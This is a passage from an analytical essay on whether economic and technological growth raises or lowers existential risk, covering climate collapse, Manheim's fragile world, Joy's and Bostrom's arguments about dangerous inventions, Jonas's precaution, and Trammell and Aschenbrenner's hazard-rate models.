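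Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, and gives the same figure for other environmental damage. Both figures are subjective judgements. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If there is a 20% chance of a global collapse this century and a 1% chance that such a collapse kills everyone, the risk of extinction by this route is 0.2%. A critic who thinks collapse is nearly certain would still get only about 1%, unless they could also argue that the survivors were more likely to die out. A 1% risk of extinction would still be terrible, and the collapse itself could kill billions.

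### Climate Endgame

Luke Kemp and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists have studied the worst cases of climate change too little to be so reassuring. They point out that most research concerns warming of 2 °C or less, although much higher warming is possible. To make the worst cases easier to study, they define terms such as "global catastrophe", which means the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of systems like the food supply.

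"Climate Endgame" is concerned less with heat killing people directly than with several dangers acting together. Warming could cause famine, which could drive migration and war between nuclear states. It could also make it harder for survivors of some other disaster to recover. In one high-emissions scenario, by 2070 about 2 billion people would live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29 °C, compared with about 30 million now. Past mass extinctions of animals and plants often coincided with large changes in the carbon cycle.

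Kemp and colleagues present this mainly as an argument for research, and it is a good one. They don't estimate the probability of extinction or describe a complete path to it. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that the high-emissions scenarios have become less plausible and that exaggerating climate risks also does harm. The UN Environment Programme now estimates that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. That could be disastrous for many countries, but the far north and much of the temperate world would remain cool enough to live in. The most plausible way for such warming to lead to extinction is through a war, in which weapons would cause many of the deaths.

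### When everything depends on everything else

The risk researcher David Manheim makes a more general argument in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), one that does not depend on any resource running out. He suggests that if technology keeps developing, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes nearly certain. Unlike World3, this argument is about technical capability as much as throughput.

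If a system needs every one of its parts, and part i fails in a given year with probability Fᵢ, the system fails that year with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ). Small chances add up over many parts just as they do over many years. A system of 1,000 parts, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, has a 63% chance of failing that year. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some animals, while a modern one may need satellites, chips, remote servers and the companies that run them.

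If each of the 1,000 parts has an independent spare with the same failure rate, the chance that some part and its spare both fail drops to about 0.1%. But spares that look independent often aren't. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down.

Markets may not correct this. A company can lose no more than everything it has, but the rest of society may lose much more when the company fails, so companies spend too little on resilience. Manheim adds that moderate spending could even make things worse. It prevents small failures, so people build more that depends on the system, and the eventual failure is larger. Society may then be unable to return to the older technology, because the equipment has been scrapped and the workers who understood it have retired.

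He says the hypothesis requires that complex systems have no simpler replacement available, that failures be rare enough for people to keep adding complexity, and that one failure either spread or strike many systems at once. He says it would be wrong if new technologies favoured robustness over efficiency, if wealth became so abundant that backups cost almost nothing, or if engineers learned to find weaknesses in advance. People have already designed one large network, the internet, to survive the loss of its parts.

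The COVID-19 pandemic partly tested this hypothesis. In 2020 governments across the world closed borders and factories, and global output fell by about 3%, but farmers still produced a record cereal harvest. A disease that killed many more farmers and drivers would have been a harder test. The hypothesis remains plausible for some systems but unproven for civilisation as a whole.

Manheim says such failures might lead to extinction, but his argument shows at most that they would lead to collapse. A server failure wouldn't stop people from growing food with hand tools. Hundreds of millions of people still farm small plots, though many of them buy fertiliser and seed, and some communities live almost entirely without modern technology. Further growth could weaken this protection if it made nearly everyone depend on the same few systems, because fewer people would then know how to live without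 them after a collapse.

Some technologies could also make a collapse far more dangerous after it began. Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra gave an example in *Double catastrophe* (2013). Suppose people cool the Earth by continually spraying particles into the upper atmosphere while greenhouse gases keep building up. A war or pandemic then stops the spraying. The particles fall out within a few years, and much of the warming they had offset arrives quickly, just as the survivors are trying to grow food without modern industry. Baum and his colleagues think the worst outcomes could include extinction. This is a real path from collapse to extinction, and unlike hunger it would reach all the survivors at once. But it depends on people choosing to use one particular technology without cutting emissions, and a growing economy could avoid that choice.

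## Does continued invention make a fatal technology likely?

The argument from fatal invention is about technical capability rather than the size of the economy. It comes from the fear that a new disease or weapon might keep killing until nobody was left, whereas hunger eases as deaths leave fewer people to feed.

### Joy's essay

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this fear to a wide audience in a Wired essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the 20th century because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. If a single microbe or tiny machine multiplied so that its numbers doubled every day, there would be more than a trillion copies after 40 days.

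Joy also expected that fewer people would be needed to carry out a mass killing. A nuclear bomb takes rare materials and highly protected information, but he thought that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the newer technologies. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with home-made bombs, and Joy considered it lucky that he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

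The risk of a mass killing depends heavily on how many people are able to cause one. If n people could each do so, and each independently has a chance p of doing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the yearly chance is 0.1% with a thousand such people and 63% with a million.

This argument assumes that capable people are as likely to be murderous as anyone else, and that knowing how to cause mass destruction is the same as being able to do it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far short of mass destruction. So Joy was describing a possible future in which machines or better methods replace laboratory skill.

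The forecasts Joy attached dates to have a mixed record. He expected molecular electronics to be enormously lucrative by 2010 and thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, quite likely by 2020, but neither happened. Joy had learned about the danger of runaway nanomachines from a book by Eric Drexler, who wrote with Chris Phoenix in 2004 that nanotechnology would not need free-roaming replicators. But Joy also predicted that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and a single data-centre chip had roughly reached that by 2022, at least for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

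Joy blamed the danger partly on growth, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research instead of pursuing "unrestricted and undirected growth". Still, he called the industrial revolution an immeasurable improvement and thought that rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing. He had a case against certain lines of research, but he would need a further reason to think that growth must keep producing more dangerous ones.

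### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, offers a more general version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than wise policy.

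Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but suppose a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have found it. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass. If millions of people had been able to destroy a city, a few hundred probably would have done it, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity.

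The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something highly illegal.
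- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where states see their vital security at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the bar this low because he wants to know when drastic policing would be justified, and mass death short of extinction could justify it. He mentions a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but mostly leaves it aside. So his hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever killed everyone. In his gloomier version of the story about easy bombs, civilization collapses but humanity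 survives, and the fighting stops when the survivors can no longer build the bombs.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four ways to devastate a civilisation

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by who does the damage and why.

| Type | How the damage happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
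| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": anyone can build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have a strong incentive to use a destructive ability | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first survives |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from an act that does slight harm | "Worse global warming": the same emissions cause 15 or 20 °C of warming |
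| 0 | Nobody intends harm, but the technology carries a hidden risk | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter |

If weapons are easy to make, the danger depends on how much damage one attack can do. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would escape. If the same effort could produce a disease able to kill billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

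The first-strike case comes from the Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower could still retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because nobody could find all its missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to attack first. Scholars disagree about how close the Cold War came to disaster. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but he also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the chance of war was always very low. He adds that a race to build superintelligent machines could create similar pressure, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

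In the warming case, no single actor could do much damage. Bostrom imagines an act that saves anyone who does it a small part of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that saving less than 1% of income would tempt that many people.

Type 0 also has a basis in history. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. They were right, but in 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one isotope of lithium. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the physicists had made a comparable mistake, everyone would have died in 1945. Physicists consider the danger from strangelets negligible. Bostrom thinks a hidden flaw in their analysis is far more likely than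 extraordinary bad luck.

If the atmosphere ignited or the Earth turned into strange matter, everyone would die. Most of the other examples could cause civilization to collapse, though an engineered disease or extreme warming might cause extinction.

### Police and world government

Bostrom considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world safe, and doubts two of them. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would be so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he favours avoiding some kinds of research. He also doubts that changing people's motives would do much to protect against weapons that are easy to make. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from such weapons by only 5% or 10%.

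This counterintuitive result follows from his assumption about how many attackers a devastating technology would require. Nobody knows the number, so he treats one, ten, a hundred and a thousand as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the required number lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so if the possibilities span three to six such steps, the risk falls by 5% to 10%.

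That leaves "extremely effective preventive policing" and effective global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would check the recordings as they arrive, and an officer would review anything suspicious and could send police. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would deal with states' incentives, for example by dismantling all nuclear weapons and inspecting every country. He thinks that with both in place, people could safely continue to develop technology even if the hypothesis is true.

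Bostrom also argues that governments might need to build such a system before the danger appears, because a discovery could spread within days and the system would take years to set up. A government could keep it on standby, though he admits that this risks what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

The Panopticon would also make mistakes. Suppose one person in a million is planning an attack, and the software finds every plotter but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. In a world of 8 billion people, it would flag 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thinks a public that had seen several great cities destroyed would support locking up innocent people at that ratio.

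The greater difficulty is that a world government with these powers could become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. This would itself be an existential catastrophe, so anyone who supports the remedy has to compare its risk with the risk it removes. Bostrom does not judge the overall balance. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

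### Constant risk and falling risk

Bostrom writes that if the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball (a fatal technology) and research continues, people will eventually draw it. This is certain only if they eventually draw every ball. If the number of possible inventions has no limit, or people can avoid some of them, a single black ball could stay in the urn forever. The long-run risk depends on how the yearly risk changes as invention continues.

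If H is the sum of all the yearly hazard rates, the cumulative risk of extinction is close to 1 − e^(−H). Extinction becomes nearly certain only if H grows without limit. Every case in the table starts at 0.1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every century | 13% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 100% |
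| Stays constant | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Falls to a half after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three | 7% | 21% | 37% | 100% |
| Halves every century | 7% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The last row assumes that the risk falls smoothly. If it drops only at the end of each century, the total is 18%.

So a falling risk isn't always enough. In the third row, the risk falls forever and extinction is still certain eventually, although its probability takes more than two million years to reach 63%. The risk has to fall fast enough, as it does in the last row.

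Anyone who claims that continued invention almost certainly leads to extinction therefore needs a reason why the risk won't fall quickly. Joy's reason was that fewer and fewer people would be needed to cause more and more deaths. In some economists' models, richer societies spend more on safety, which is a reason to expect the risk to fall. The risk may also fall because some inventions protect people from other inventions.

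### Whether later inventions protect against earlier ones

In the simplest version of the urn, each ball is independent of the others. Suppose each dangerous invention adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of extinction, and nobody ever finds a defence. After ten such inventions, the risk is about 1% a year and rises with each new one. If a completely effective defence arrives 20 years after each invention, each carries a total risk of about 2%. Ten then carry a combined risk of about 18%, and the danger ends if no more arrive. The delay before a defence therefore matters as much as the number of dangerous inventions.

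Bostrom accepts that inventions are related. He suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, or balls joined by elastic bands, so that several come out together. He wants people to develop protective technologies before the dangers they protect against. He also says that a defence can close a vulnerability once it becomes affordable, but that for some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, no adequate defence may be possible.

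In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković goes further and calls random draws from an urn a suspicious model of the real world. Engineers build each technology from earlier ones through long testing, so he thinks researchers could map the possible technologies in advance, identify the fatal ones (the black balls) and avoid developing them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who knows which parts are likely to fail without knowing everything about the car.

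This is a good criticism of the metaphor, but mechanics know about failures because many cars have already broken down. Joy knew computing as well as almost anyone and still misjudged nanotechnology, and the designers of Castle Bravo misjudged their own bomb. The apocalyptic residual could also use an accurate map to decide where to look. Ćirković also proposes opposing totalitarian regimes and ideologies, which he argues create many of these people. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution. There are excellent reasons to oppose totalitarianism, but a novel is weak evidence about terrorists, and on Bostrom's assumption even halving their number would reduce the risk only slightly.

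Smallpox shows that protection can succeed and later weaken. The disease killed perhaps 300 million people in the 20th century, and vaccination had wiped it out by 1980. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, so most people now alive have no immunity. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. The team wanted a better vaccine, but the work also suggested that eradication may not be permanent. The world is less safe from smallpox than it seemed in 1980, but it is still safer than it was in 1950 because governments hold large stocks of the vaccine.

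Joy thought defences against the new technologies would be at least as dangerous as the threats. A nanotechnological immune system for the planet, for example, might attack the planet itself. This is clearly not true of all defences, since vaccines are less dangerous than the diseases they prevent. But it would be equally wrong to assume that a defence will always be found, since nobody has found a reliable one against a large nuclear attack in eighty years of trying.

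Techno-optimists can also point to natural dangers, such as asteroids, that only technology can stop. This is true, but these dangers pose little risk over a few centuries. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the long survival of *Homo sapiens* to estimate that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. A new technology that added even 0.01% a year would outweigh the benefit of removing all natural risk.

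### Jonas's rule

If nobody can tell whether the next invention will be a weapon or a defence, someone still has to decide whether to develop it. The philosopher Hans Jonas described technology as an "infinite forward-thrust" of the human race in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people should give forecasts of ruin more weight than forecasts of benefit, a rule he called the "heuristics of fear". Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, describes this approach as a check on "unfettered growth and blind innovation" and notes that scholars generally credit Jonas with the theory behind the precautionary principle.

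Jonas gave several reasons. Evolution proceeds in small steps and can tolerate mistakes, while technology takes large steps quickly. Once a development begins, it becomes harder to stop or correct. Above all, he thought nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, because people who never agreed to the risk would also lose everything. He even considered whether an ecological crisis might require a well-meaning tyranny. Dinneen interprets this as another use of fear to persuade people to change willingly while they still can.

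Critics object that the rule would forbid protective technologies too. Suppose a new way of making vaccines adds 0.01 percentage points to this century's risk of extinction, because somebody might misuse it, and removes 0.05 points by stopping engineered diseases. Ruin can be forecast whether or not people develop it, so they can't decide by following the gloomier forecast. If they compare the probabilities, they will develop it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued similarly in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing.

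Jonas's partial answer was to allow people to take the highest risks to prevent the worst evil, but not to improve a life that is already tolerable. On this reading, his rule could allow the vaccine but not Andreessen's thousandfold increase in energy use. But inventors can easily describe a dangerous project as a defence. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb said they needed it in case Hitler got one first, and they kept working after Germany's defeat. Jonas's rule works best as a way to put the burden of proof on people who want to take an irreversible risk, though they would still have to estimate the risk of waiting.

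### Predictions that failed

One reason to ignore forecasts of ruin is that so many have been wrong. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor traces a century of them. After the First World War, writers and politicians across the West began to predict that new weapons would end civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, which Landau-Taylor says is about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century. Later generations expected the end from radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. He concludes that people want technological apocalypses much more often than they get them.

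He admits that each prediction deserves its own assessment, and some of his examples don't count as failures. Nobody can know whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter unless one is fought. He correctly says that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the upper atmosphere faster than the models predicted, but sunlight also heated the smoke and made it rise, a process the models depend on. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a nuclear war between America and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Climate change is still under way, so it is too early to count it as a failed prediction. The clearest failures on his list are Baldwin's air war, Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s and the early predictions about resources and pollution.

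Some warnings did not come true because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor himself says that rivers and city air became cleaner after rich countries made industry install filters and treat its waste. Jonas expected this, and said in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* that people prophesy doom to avert it, and that it would be most unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things turned out less badly. A summary of his chapter *The Heuristics of Fear* says he hoped that people would believe him and so prove him wrong.

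This defence works for CFCs, which governments restricted, but not for every failed warning. The famine Ehrlich predicted didn't happen, mainly because farmers adopted better seeds and used more fertiliser, as techno-optimists would have expected. If every failed prophecy counted as a successful warning, no evidence could show that a prophet had been mistaken.

Another reply to Landau-Taylor is that nobody would survive to see a prediction of extinction come true, so people looking back will always find that such predictions failed, however dangerous the world is. But this reply works only for predictions of extinction. Baldwin and Ehrlich predicted disasters that would have left plenty of witnesses, so their mistakes do count against them.

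Even for extinction, the reply may be weaker than it seems. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's survival is evidence of safety in the same way.

Whether survival counts as evidence makes little practical difference here, because the record is so short. Suppose yearly extinction risks of 0.1% and 1% seemed equally likely in 1945. Humanity had a 92% chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026 at the lower risk and a 44% chance at the higher one. If survival counts as evidence, the lower risk is now about twice as likely as the higher. But at a yearly risk of 0.01%, the chance of surviving those years was 99%, so the record is little help in distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01%.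 Over the next thousand years, a yearly risk of 0.1% would mean a 63% chance of extinction, compared with about 10% for a yearly risk of 0.01%.

Smaller disasters provide better evidence, because people survive to count them. If new weapons and diseases had often threatened to kill everyone since 1900, some of them would probably have killed a tenth or a third of humanity, but none did. According to Bostrom, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half as many people as his threshold of 15% of humanity. This is a good reason to doubt that the risk from war and disease has been very high so far. It is much weaker evidence about dangers that would not cause smaller disasters first, such as a flammable atmosphere or the superintelligence that Yudkowsky expects to kill everybody within seconds.

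## Can faster growth make extinction less likely?

If people keep inventing, their long-run survival depends on whether the yearly risk of extinction falls, and how fast. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that growth can lower this risk. They conclude that anyone who worries about humanity's survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Their argument is hard to dismiss because they accept much of the critics' case, including that technology has probably made the world more dangerous and that it may get more dangerous still before it gets safer.

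Aschenbrenner was at Columbia University when he wrote the first version, some years before he worked at OpenAI. In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He and Trammell use "growth" to mean growth in technology, which they measure by the consumption it makes possible. They study existential risk, which includes more than extinction.

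### How the model changed

Aschenbrenner (2019) wrote the hazard rate in *Existential Risk and Growth* as δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β). C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls and laboratory protection, and δ̄ sets the overall scale. A 1% rise in consumption raises the risk by ε%, and a 1% rise in safety goods lowers it by β%. If the share of workers and scientists working on safety stays fixed, C and H grow at the same rate. The risk then shrinks towards zero if β is larger than ε, and grows without limit if ε is larger.

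A society can do better by moving people into safety work as it gets richer. Aschenbrenner found that if ε is only moderately larger than β, the risk under this approach rises for a while and then falls. If ε is much larger and research soon yields less and less, nothing prevents an eventual catastrophe. Aschenbrenner (2020) kept the title and main result in a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

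Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) replaced that paper with a simpler model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set it out in full that December in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They dropped the workers, the scientists and the growing population, and let technology advance by itself at a steady rate. They also added dangers that come from developing new technology. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which rate of technological growth minimizes total risk. They conclude that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk. The new question is better because, if there is a safest rate, the world could already be exceeding it.

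The hazard function of December 2024 is δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, and actual consumption is A × x.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the authors' example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Hazard rate: the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe | 0.1% today |
| A | Level of technology: what people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety | Grows by 2% a year |
| x | Share of that consumption they keep, so 1 − x is what they give up for safety | 1 at first, falling later |
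| α | How strongly better technology raises the risk | 1 |
| β | How strongly giving up consumption lowers the risk | 2 |
| γ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer | 1.5 |
| δ̄ | A constant that sets the overall scale | 0.00012 |

People give up consumption by paying for things like pandemic detection, or by banning profitable but risky production methods. With these values, doubling the level of technology doubles the risk if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the risk to a quarter. So if technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves and the risk falls by half. Holding consumption constant as technology grows reduces the risk whenever β is larger than α.

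### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose the yearly risk of extinction, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. The total hazard X, which is the sum of the yearly risks, is then X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA, where Ȧ is the speed of technological advance at level A. The risk is divided by Ȧ because people spend less time near each level when technology advances faster. If they go through a dangerous stage twice as fast, that stage adds half as much to X. For example, a hazard of 0.2% a year gives a cumulative risk of 18% if the stage lasts 100 years, but 9.5% if it lasts 50.

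If technology stops advancing, the yearly risk stays constant and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again. If such shocks kept recurring, one of those standoffs would eventually end in catastrophe.

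This seems to be a reason for speed if X is finite, because going faster then lowers it. If X is infinite, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed, so going faster can't make one more likely, but it can make the catastrophe happen sooner. At a constant yearly risk of 0.01%, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, and at 0.1% only 1,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy where a catastrophe is inevitable.

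Faster growth can raise the risk to people alive now even when it lowers the total risk. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1% for the next 50 years, 0.3% for the 50 years after that, and almost nothing from then on, for a total of 18%. Doubling the speed cuts the total to 9.5%, but all of that risk falls within the next 50 years, when the slower path carries a risk of only 5%. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of Aschenbrenner's early draft noticed that faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely over the first hundred years. In their slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

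The acceleration also has to last. If a boom ends in a slump that returns progress to its old path, people have spent extra time at a more dangerous level of technology and are no closer to safety.

A participant in another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thought the argument would probably fail if the peak risk was high enough. This is wrong if people must cross the peak at some point, since there is more reason to cross a more dangerous stage quickly. But it is right if they can stay below the peak for a long time. Waiting 500 years at a yearly risk of 0.01% adds up to a risk of about 5%, which is much better than crossing a peak with a 30% risk. The waiting can't go on for ever, but few people who want to slow down are proposing to stop for ever. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, on the Progress Forum, makes the general point that standing still carries risks of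 its own, but these aren't necessarily greater than the risks of going on.

### Why richer people might buy more safety

The time argument gives no reason to expect that a safe stage exists, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner do. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so someone earning $100,000 a year can give up a tenth of their income for safety much more easily than someone earning $1,000.

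In the model, a planner chooses x by weighing consumption against the risk of extinction. Consuming 1% more brings a benefit proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. It also raises the hazard rate, δ, by β%, for a loss of β × δ × v, where v is the value the planner places on humanity's future. At the best choice of x, the benefit equals the loss, so δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv).

While people are poor, the benefit of consuming outweighs the cost even at x = 1, so they give up nothing and the risk rises with technology. Later the planner starts to hold x down. If γ is above 1, C^(1−γ) shrinks as people get richer while v levels off, so the risk the planner accepts keeps falling, fast enough for total risk to stay finite. This rise and fall in risk is called the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality follows such a curve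 as countries develop. Others later applied the curve to pollution.

The curve can appear even if the planner doesn't care much about distant generations. In the paper's example, the planner discounts the future by 2% a year, and growing wealth is enough to produce the curve. A planner who expects faster growth later is also more careful now, because there is more to lose.

The example begins in 1949, when two superpowers first had nuclear weapons. The yearly risk reaches 0.1% in 2024 and peaks around 2049, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 2024 onwards is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. In the same model, permanently cutting the yearly risk by a tenth would raise it by nearly 3 points. Several of the numbers were chosen to make the illustration clear, so the example is weak evidence about the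 true odds, but the comparison suggests that work aimed directly at safety can reduce risk much more than speeding up growth in general.

In the model's safe future, potential consumption grows by 2% a year in the long run but actual consumption by only 0.8%, because x falls by 1.2% a year. After two centuries at that rate, people would consume about 9% of what they could and give up the rest for safety. This is not the future Andreessen has in mind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention his manifesto and say their paper provides no support for keeping x close to 1. Today x is very close to 1. Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures against smaller disasters.

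This part of the argument depends on γ being above 1. If γ is exactly 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, and the chosen risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is so slow that a catastrophe is eventually certain. Stevenson and Wolfers found this logarithmic relationship between income and life satisfaction. Survey answers may not show what people would trade for their lives, and many macroeconomists use values of γ between 1 and 2. But Raj Chetty, one of the economists whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite in favour of a value above 1, put the average estimate from 33 studies of working hours at about 1. So the evidence doesn't establish that wealth alone would lower the risk fast enough.

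### Dangers that come with each step

The risk discussed so far is state risk, which builds up with every year that people spend at a given level of technology. The chance that an asteroid will hit, or that someone will fire the missiles that already exist, grows with time. Transition risk comes from each new step in technology. Teller's colleagues, for example, considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. That danger lay in the first test, and testing a year earlier or later would not have changed it. Bostrom's urn of inventions also illustrates transition risk. *State vs. step risk*, a page on an effective altruism wiki, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

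If each new technology has a fixed chance of killing everyone, developing them faster doesn't change the total risk. Twenty inventions at 1% each carry a combined risk of 18%, whether people make them in 20 years or 200. If faster development leaves less time for testing and so doubles the risk of each invention, the combined risk is 33%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by adding the speed of progress to the hazard function: δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β. With x fixed, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ and halves the time needed to cross a stage, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore lowers the total hazard if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, as in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of invention. In the last two rows of the table, ζ is 2 for the inventions, and crossing the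 stage at today's speed would take 100 years.

| Source of the risk | Half speed | Today's speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% for every year of the stage | 33% | 18% | 9.5% |
| 20 inventions at 1% each, whatever the speed | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 20 inventions at 1% each, rising in proportion to speed | 9.5% | 18% | 33% |
| The yearly risk and the speed-dependent inventions together | 39% | 33% | 40% |

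When both kinds of risk are present, there is a safest speed, and with these made-up numbers it is today's. It would be half as fast if the inventions were four times as dangerous, or twice as fast if the yearly risk were four times as high instead.

The December 2025 paper makes a similar argument. Web Smith quotes from it in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. According to the quoted passage, faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate is "strictly convex" in the rate of experimentation, meaning that it rises more than in proportion. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Smith takes this to mean that slowing down almost never makes people safer. That doesn't follow, because the safest growth rate could be above zero and still lower than the present one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that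 if all the risk came from new steps, the safest thing would be to stop.

They also find that a good planner can make faster growth much safer. Once people are giving up consumption for safety, speeding up lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), a condition far easier to meet than ζ below 1. For the 20 inventions whose risk doubles when people hurry, with β at 2 and γ at 1.5 as before, doubling the speed now reduces the total risk from 18% to about 12%, instead of raising it to 33%. This assumes the planner's view of the future's value stays the same.

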